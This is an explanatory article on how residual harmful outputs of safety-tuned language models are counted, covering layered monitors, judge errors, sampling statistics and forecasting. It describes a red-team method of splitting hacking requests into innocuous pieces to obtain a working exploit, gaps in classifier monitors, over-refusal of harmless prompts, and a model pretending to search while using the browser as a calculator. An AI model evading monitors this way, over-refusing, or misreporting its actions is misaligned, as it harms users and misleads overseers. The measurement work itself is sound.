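# Counting the harmful outputs that remain after safety fine-tuning, and the false positives that human reviewers must sort

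## What is counted, and how a check can be wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to written requests. Some requests are harmful, such as those for help with poisons, malware, fraud or stalking. Developers therefore use safety fine-tuning, further training that teaches the model to refuse such requests or handle them safely. This works most of the time. The residual harmful rate is the share of cases in which the model still produces a harmful output.

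The measured rate of harmful outputs depends on where in the system someone counts, whether they count prompts, responses, conversations or people, and what they call harmful. It also depends on the mistakes made by the people or software doing the checking.

### The path of a request

Most people use a model as part of a larger system. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A harmful request can therefore fail in one product and succeed in the other even though the model is the same.

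OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system layer by layer (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). Suppose a user asks for a better way to grow a toxin. The first layer is the model's own training, which should make it refuse. If the model starts to comply instead, small classifiers may detect this. They monitor the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they find one, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check reads it and either blocks the rest or lets it continue.

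OpenAI uses those activation classifiers for higher-risk cases. A two-tier monitor scans every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second tier, a model trained to reason about safety policy, checks what the first tier flags and blocks high-risk responses. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may then go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person.

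An output counts as blocked if the model refuses or if a separate filter stops the text before the user receives it. Each layer can miss harmful outputs in a different way. In a made-up example of the two-tier monitor, the topic classifier sends 95 of 100 harmful responses to the second tier, which blocks 90% of them. That makes 85 or 86 blocked and 14 or 15 delivered, including five that improving the second tier would not stop because the classifier never sent them there.

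Anthropic arranges its cybersecurity safeguards in much the same way. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and sends anything related to hacking to a trained classifier. If the two together flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions softer measures, such as adding instructions mid-conversation to steer a reply away from harm, and summarising many interactions at once to find abuse that shows only in aggregate. Such summaries can lead to a ban or a better filter, but only after the user has received the text.

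Developers often count harmful outputs after the model responds but before the filters act. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the system-level safeguards to see how the model behaves by itself. Anthropic does the same, but reports results both with and without the system prompt of its consumer site (standing instructions that precede every conversation). On harmful test prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses gave no help toward the harm without the system prompt, compared with 99.53% with it. The residual harmful rate was therefore 5.33% without the system prompt and 0.47% with it, an elevenfold difference. Neither figure includes the production filters, so the full product presumably does better on the same prompts.

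### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

A harmful prompt does not always lead to a harmful response, though the two are easy to confuse. When a model refuses a request for a bomb recipe, the exchange shows what the user wanted but contains no harmful output. A harmless prompt can also get a harmful response, as when someone asks for a joke about their neighbours and the model answers with an ethnic slur.

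*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labels 42,000 prompt-response pairs from seven models. Labels on the prompts agreed only weakly with labels on the whole exchanges, mostly because many prompts labelled malicious received safe responses. Harmful responses were rare. Google's Gemma models had the highest average rate of any model family, at 5.55%.

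Whether a prompt draws a harmful response also depends on the model. Of 509 prompts that the paper compares across seven models, only 18 drew a harmful response from all seven. Another 43 drew one from all three Gemma models and from no others, which the paper attributes to the training data and methods that models of one family share. A developer who counts harmful prompts is therefore measuring what its users ask for. If it tests its model with prompts that made another model fail, it may be testing for the wrong weaknesses.

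*GLiGuard* (2026), a moderation model, separately labels whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and whether the response refuses. If it detects a refusal, it also marks the response safe. This is sensible when the response only refuses, but risky when it refuses and then helps anyway.

Anthropic found that most of the gap in failures between Fable 5.1 and the previous release came from replies about illegal drugs. The model typically refused the explicit request, then gave closely related operational detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders counted many such replies as failures, even where the text discouraged drug use, whereas a classifier that stops at the refusal would have counted none of them.

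### Prompts, responses, conversations, users

Suppose a model holds 100 conversations and gives ten responses in each, and ten of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The rate per response is 1%. The rate per conversation is 10% if the harmful responses fall in ten different conversations, but 1% if they all fall in one. A report that used the rate per conversation would make the first case look ten times worse, even though the number of harmful responses is the same.

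Published figures show the same effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week, or 100 per million messages and 700 per million users. The share of users is higher because a person sends many messages in a week, and one message with such signs is enough to count that person. These are signs of distress in users rather than harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies.

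The same document gives two figures for suicide: 0.15% of users, based on explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages, based on explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The threefold difference between them means very little because the figures differ in both unit and definition.

A change in the unit counted often comes with a harder test. In its child safety tests without a system prompt, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful prompts and behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of conversations. Some of the gap arises because a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. The simulated users also follow a script of personas and tactics that a single prompt lacks, and we can't tell from these two figures how much each cause contributes.

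The failure rate similarly depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through about 63% of the time.

Harm can also be spread across several responses so that no single one contains it. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, split hacking tasks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Someone reading Fable's responses one at a time would have found each of them permissible. In four of the ten such sessions that Anthropic reports, the testers ended up with a working exploit, though only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

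### What counts as harm

Two people can agree on the unit and still get different totals from the same transcripts because they define harm differently. A strict rule counts any compliance, while a narrower one counts only help that somebody could use.

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, uses a fairly strict rule, under which a model has complied if it produces substantive content that responds to the harmful request, even in part. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) also counts partial help, but only if it is actionable. It labels replies that engage with the request but stay general as "deflected". A reply that recounts the history of a nerve agent without giving steps for making it could well count as compliance under the first rule, but would be a deflection under the second.

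Treating every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful can produce false positives. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran four models on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts that a model should decline, and used a small classifier to sort the replies into refusing, hedging and engaging. Anthropic's models had low measured refusal rates because they often directed people to support services instead of refusing outright, and the classifier labelled those replies as engaging. The replies gave no harmful help, and they would have counted as refusals under the rule in *SomaliBench Eval*, which treats redirection as refusal.

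It is safer to check for harm before checking for refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses this order. Its judge first checks whether the answer gives usable help toward the harmful goal, and checks for a refusal only if it doesn't. An answer that opens with a warning but then gives such help still counts as harmful. Answers that degenerate into repetition or remain uncertain count as neither harmful nor refused but stay in the total, which lowers the harmful rate. With 10 harmful answers, 80 refusals and 10 unusable ones, the rate is 10%; without the unusable answers, it would be 11.1%.

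The judge in these studies is a language model, and safety-trained language models sometimes refuse to label harmful text. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge declined 34 of 800 items, and a human author labelled them instead. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the judge is told that the text already exists and that declining to label it prevents no harm. Some items still needed a second model, and a few needed a person. Discarding such items would be a mistake, because a judge seems more likely to refuse the worst material than the mildest.

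### The four outcomes of a check

Once the unit and the definition are fixed, each item is either harmful or harmless, and the judge either flags it or lets it pass. A flag means only that the item may be harmful; no person has looked at it yet. Here are made-up results for 1,000 responses:

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
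| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of harmful items, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the judge flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 95%.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, which in this example is 80 out of 125, or 64%. People often confuse it with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless responses that get flagged. That rate is only 5% here, even though 36% of the flags are wrong. Precision also falls as harmful responses become rarer, even if the judge remains just as good at telling them from harmless ones.

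The rows of the table depend on knowing which responses are harmful. In practice, that knowledge comes from adjudication, in which a person judges each response, and people make mistakes too.

The same table describes a whole system if "refused or blocked" replaces "flagged". A false positive is then an over-refusal, meaning a harmless request that the system wrongly refuses. Efforts to stop more harm often increase over-refusals. By Anthropic's figures, the system prompt that cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses to harmful prompts from 5.33% to 0.47% also raised its refusals of harmless prompts from zero to 0.34%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found a steeper tradeoff when it tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

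Users notice the second effect quickly. The question "What is protein?" was once enough to make Claude Fable 5 hand the conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

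A check can therefore distort a count of residual harm by missing harmful outputs or by flagging harmless ones. The 20 missed responses in the table are among 875 that nobody has a reason to open. The 45 false flags go to a reviewer, and any that the reviewer misjudges can end up in a safety dataset labeled "harmful".

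## Counting harmful answers to a fixed set of test prompts

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs it on a fixed list of harmful requests. A judge labels the answers, and the developer reports the share that are harmful. A second list, of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, shows how often the model wrongly refuses. Because the lists stay the same, the developer can compare the results with those of the next model.

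OpenAI scores both lists automatically for its evaluations hub. An answer to a harmful prompt passes if it breaks none of OpenAI's content rules, and an answer to a harmless prompt passes if the model did what the user asked. A score of 0.98 on the harmful list would mean that 2% of responses were still harmful. OpenAI also built a harder "challenge" set to measure progress, since a model that passes nearly every standard prompt has little room to improve its score on them.

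The choice of prompts can greatly change the result. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of its training. On a prompt set called SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the untuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% for the final version of the Instruct model. On another set, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4% and 9.8%. With the same judge labelling the answers, the final model's unsafe rate was about two and a half times as high on AILuminate as on SORRY-Bench. An earlier stage of the same training had lower rates on both sets, 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate.

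An average can also hide a high failure rate in one category. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives harmless-response rates of 97.84% for that model and 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, a category Anthropic had only just added. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these requests and Opus 4.6 on less than 5%. In a hypothetical test with 16 equal categories, a 25% failure rate in one and none in the others gives an overall failure rate of 1.6%. Adding or dropping a category can therefore change the overall rate even if the model stays the same.

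### What developers publish

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The rates in this table are for Claude models from earlier in the year. The first two rows come from the summary in *Section 8*, and the last two come from Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1.

| Model and setting | Harmful responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
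|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, consumer site's system prompt | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The first two rows show the usual tradeoff. Mythos Preview refuses fewer harmless prompts than Opus 4.6 but gives more harmful answers. Comparisons between rows from different cards are less reliable because Anthropic revises its test sets between releases. The comparison of Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt avoids this problem because both results come from the same card.

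A system prompt can also hide a weakness that remains in the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors did. Updates to the consumer site's system prompt largely corrected this. Someone who uses the models without that prompt presumably still gets the worse behaviour.

Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, rarely refused harmless requests but gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Claude Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic also tested it as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards it has in production. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

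On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse is hard to compare with Anthropic's 5.33%, because jailbreaks are a harder test than plain requests and because a response that isn't a refusal may still give no harmful help.

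Such figures can go out of date quickly, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, had access to several variants before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a test of requests for help with evading biological screening. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. These results all came within about two weeks.

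The figures reported for an older model can change. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that it took the comparison values for earlier models from recent snapshots, so they may differ slightly from those in the original cards. The card also plots results against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. Reasoning effort matters for safety rates too.

### Reasoning traces and missing answers

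Many models write out their reasoning in a trace before the final answer. The trace can contain harmful help even if the final answer is a refusal. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide the trace, but anyone who runs an open model can read it.

Latif and colleagues therefore calculate one unsafe rate for the final answer alone and another that counts a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer gives substantive help toward the harmful request. The answer-only rate is closer to what users receive from a product that hides the trace, but it would miss text that users of an open model can copy from the trace.

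A model may also use up its length limit on reasoning and never reach an answer. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts, gets 800 final answers, and finds 40 of them harmful. The harmful rate is 5% if the tester counts only the 800 answers, and 4% if the 200 missing answers count as refusals. If all 200 would have been harmful had the model finished, the rate would be 24%. Latif and colleagues leave missing answers out of the answer-only rate and report the share of responses that contained an answer. When a prompt has several answers, they first average within that prompt, so that prompts with more finished answers don't count for more.

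They used these rules to test Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The weights stay the same, so a difference between the two modes can't come from different training:

| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
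| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking mode raised the unsafe rate at every model size. Missing answers had hidden a little of this effect. When the comparison covered only prompts answered in both modes, the increase grew from 5.7 to 6.2 percentage points for the smallest model and from 2.5 to 3.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model. These models are small and have high failure rates, and the result may not carry over to larger ones, but it is a good reason to report the reasoning setting with any unsafe rate.

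When Claude Fable 5's safeguards route a request to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable's own answer is also missing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside groups handled this when testing Fable's abilities. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, included the substitute answers in a blended score. Vals AI, another tester, published one score that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, the software recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the response, so a tester reading only the responses could have missed it. In a safety test, a harmless substitute answer is a success for the product, but it doesn't show how Fable would have answered.

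### What a clean test can rule out

A model that passes all 300 prompts in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on a share p of prompts like these, the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For any number of trials n, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a model that received a million harmful requests a day could give up to 100 harmful answers a day without contradicting the test result.

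A few failures push the bound up. For 300 trials, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Failures in 300 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Latif and colleagues use the Wilson interval to put lower and upper bounds on the failure rate, because it works well when failures are few. With x failures in n trials, the bounds are (x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five failures in 313 trials give an observed rate of 1.6% and an interval from 0.7% to 3.7%.

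Comparing two models' failure rates can take thousands of prompts. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 2%, a test needs about 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 prompts each, the worse model could easily show fewer failures. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but answers to the same prompt are not. Suppose a developer gets 30,000 answers by asking 300 prompts 100 times each. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the standard correction divides 30,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 600 independent trials. The developer has learned much more about those 300 prompts than about other prompts. The calculations also assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

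### The same request, 10,000 times

Repeating a prompt measures how often that prompt leads to a harmful answer. A model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. A test that takes one greedy answer per prompt can't find that harmful answer.

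In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark with a trained judge. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests contained no jailbreaks. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

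They tested five small open-weight models, all with safety fine-tuning. Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 sampled answers, more than three million per model. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
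| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests and Phi-4 on three. Their Wilson intervals, 0.7% to 3.7% and 0.3% to 2.8%, mostly overlap, so the greedy test is weak evidence of a difference between the two models. After 10,000 samples, the difference is obvious. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples but less safe after about 1,000.

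The 74.0% is a share of requests, and the share of harmful responses could be far smaller. If each of those requests produced a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, only 0.074% of all responses would be harmful. The count is also very sensitive to judge mistakes, since one wrong flag in 10,000 responses is enough for a request to be counted.

None of the five is a frontier model. The largest AI companies put more work into safety training and add filters around their products, so the 74.0% is not a good estimate for Claude or ChatGPT. But a single greedy answer is a weak test of any model that samples its answers, because the most probable answer can be harmless when a rarer one is harmful.

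### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute and is still not enough for rarer harm. If a request leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 10,000 samples will contain one on average, but about 37% of the time they will contain none.

Angell and colleagues get around this with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They make a less safe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. They then sample answers from the copy and correct for the fact that it gives harmful answers more often than the original.

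The correction takes a few lines of algebra. For one request, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer is

Q = Σ p(x) h(x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now let q(x) be the probability that the less safe copy gives answer x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

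Q = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

This is an average over answers drawn from the copy, in which each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. That fraction is the likelihood ratio. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the copy, the estimate is

Q̂ = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The original gives it with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.2, so each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 answers from the copy, it appears about 100 times, which gives the correct estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. The typical error of this estimate is about 9%. Five hundred answers from the original would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

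Real models can phrase a harmful answer in a great many ways, and the ratio differs for each. The estimate is still right on average, but it can vary a lot between runs. The worst case is a harmful answer that the original gives fairly often and the copy almost never gives. Most runs don't include that answer, so their estimates are too low. The rare run that does include it gives it a huge weight, so its estimate is far too high.

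In theory, a perfect copy would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original gives them, so that q(x) = p(x)h(x)/Q. Every likelihood ratio would then equal Q, and a single sample would be enough. But building this copy requires already knowing Q, so Angell and colleagues search for a practical approximation. They adjust how strongly the copy differs from the original, how far to blend the two, and whether to have the original generate the rest of an answer after the opening. They choose the settings on 10% of the requests and then use the same copy for all requests.

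Most of the estimates from 1,000 samples per request agreed closely with direct counts from 10,000. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The savings were similar for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

The method rests on several assumptions:

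- The copy must be able to give every harmful answer that the original can. Blending in some of the original model guarantees this, although an answer that is possible but very rare can still spoil the estimate.
- The tester must be able to calculate the probability of a whole answer under both models. A developer can do this, and so can anyone with an open model. A customer who only receives text from a company's servers can't.
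- The judge must be right about answers from the copy, which may look different from the ones it usually sees.

Direct counts from 10,000 samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so the close agreement supports the estimates only in the range where direct counting works. The estimates could plausibly stay accurate at one in a million, but this comparison can't show that.

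### Forecasting the worst requests

Accurate estimates for the test requests don't cover the requests that nobody tested. A product may receive a million requests for every thousand in the test, and the worst of them will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

One method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every test answer was safe, because a query with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm is more worrying than one with a 1-in-a-billion chance. The method ranks the test queries by this probability and estimates how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. In a test of 1,000 queries, the cutoff for the top 1% is roughly the highest probability to expect among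 100 queries, and the cutoff for the top 0.1% is roughly the highest to expect among 1,000.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁹ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻²·⁷, or roughly 1 in 460. So a test that produced no harmful answers can still be used to predict them at larger scale.

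The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. The worst of n queries sits where that share is 1/n, so setting aψ + b = −log n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Since a is negative, this score rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

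To test this, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

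Some forecasts were badly wrong, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of at least 3,000. Such large errors aren't surprising when a line is fitted to ten points, because one unusual query can change the forecast a lot.

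Most of these forecasts also used a stand-in for harm. Sampling enough answers to measure every elicitation probability would have taken too much compute, so the researchers usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, which takes a single pass through the model. But the model may be very unlikely to produce that sentence and much more likely to give the same information in other words.

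Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives any answer the judge labels harmful, and the method is efficient enough to repeat for a whole test set. They then use extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on requests outside the test. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

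### Why a test-set rate is not a rate in live use

Both forecasting methods need test requests that resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Their simulated attackers also don't adapt, whereas a real attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. Developers don't design standard test sets to match live traffic. They choose prompts to cover each policy area, often in similar numbers, and may add hard ones because the easy ones no longer separate good models from bad.

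The mix of prompts alone can change the measured rate many times over. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of drug requests and 0.1% of fraud requests, a test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 2.55%. But if 2% of the harmful requests in live use are about drugs and 98% are about fraud, the live rate for these requests is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%, so the test overstates it about thirteenfold. With the live proportions reversed, the live rate would be about 4.9%, and the test would understate it by almost half.

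A test made up entirely of harmful prompts also measures the failure rate only among harmful requests, not among all requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model fails on 0.2% of those, they produce two harmful responses per million requests. If the model also responds harmfully to one in 100,000 harmless requests, those add about ten per million, five times as many, and the test would find none of them.

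In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results on challenging prompts separately from its forecast of how the amount of disallowed content will change once people use the model. To estimate the rate of harmful outputs in real use from a test score, a developer would need to know how often people make each kind of request, how they word it and how many times they try, which requires looking at real conversations.

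## Estimating harmful outputs in live use by sampling

A popular product has far more conversations than people can read, so its developer has to read a sample and estimate how many of the rest are harmful. In the examples that follow, a conversation is harmful if the user received at least one harmful output in it.

### Flags and user reports

Flags are the easiest thing to count. If a judge flags 100,000 of 10 million conversations, the flag rate is 1%. The prevalence of harm could be much lower, because many flags may be wrong, or higher, because the judge misses some harm. The number of flags also depends on the judge's threshold, and lowering it may double the number of flags from the same traffic.

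User reports have other gaps. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. They point out that users don't report many harms, sometimes because they want the content, and that rare kinds of harm produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports are probably an even worse guide to the misuse of chatbots, because someone who receives instructions for a scam has usually asked for them.

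### What a random sample costs

A simple random sample avoids these problems. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the harmful share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share of the traffic. But when harmful conversations are rare, this method requires many labels. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who labels 10,000 will find one harmful conversation on average. The relative error of the estimate depends on how many harmful conversations the sample contains. Getting within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence takes about 96 of them, so reviewers would have to label about 960,000 conversations.

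OpenAI can use samples of this size because a model labels them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million uniformly sampled ChatGPT conversations from four releases, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. To predict before release how often a new model would misbehave, they took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response.

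These forecasts were much better than those from OpenAI's challenge prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models fail. Among types of disallowed content whose live rate changed by at least half, forecasts from the resampled conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenge prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the live ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the live rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the test setup and the live product.

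Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. WildChat did far worse on failures involving tools and multi-step tasks, which are scarce in old chats.

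Even very large random samples are likely to miss the rarest harms. With 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations, and one case is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias.

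### Sampling by judge score

The standard way to do this is stratified sampling, which uses the judge to decide where to look but leaves the labelling to people (or to a better judge):

1. Run the judge on all the traffic and split the conversations into parts by score. The simplest split is flagged and unflagged.
2. Draw a random sample from each part, taking a larger fraction of the suspicious ones, and record the fraction.
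3. Label every conversation in the samples.
4. Weight each label by the inverse of its sampling probability. If the developer labels one conversation in 100, each labelled conversation stands for 100.

If part h contains N_h conversations, and x_h of the n_h labelled ones are harmful, the estimated number of harmful conversations is

Ĥ = Σ N_h × (x_h / n_h),

where the sum runs over the parts. Survey statisticians call the general version, in which every item can have its own sampling probability, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is closely related to the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use on a single request, but the developer draws extra suspicious conversations instead of answers from a less safe model.

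In a hypothetical set of 10 million conversations, the judge flags 100,000. Reviewers label 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 100 harmful. They also label 5,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and find one harmful.

| | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Each stands for | Estimated harmful | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 to 12,000 |
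| Unflagged | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 50 to 11,000 |

The total is 11,980 harmful conversations, a residual harmful rate of about 0.12%. Without the weights, the 101 harmful conversations among the 6,000 labelled would give a rate of 1.7%, or about 168,000 in 10 million, which is far too high.

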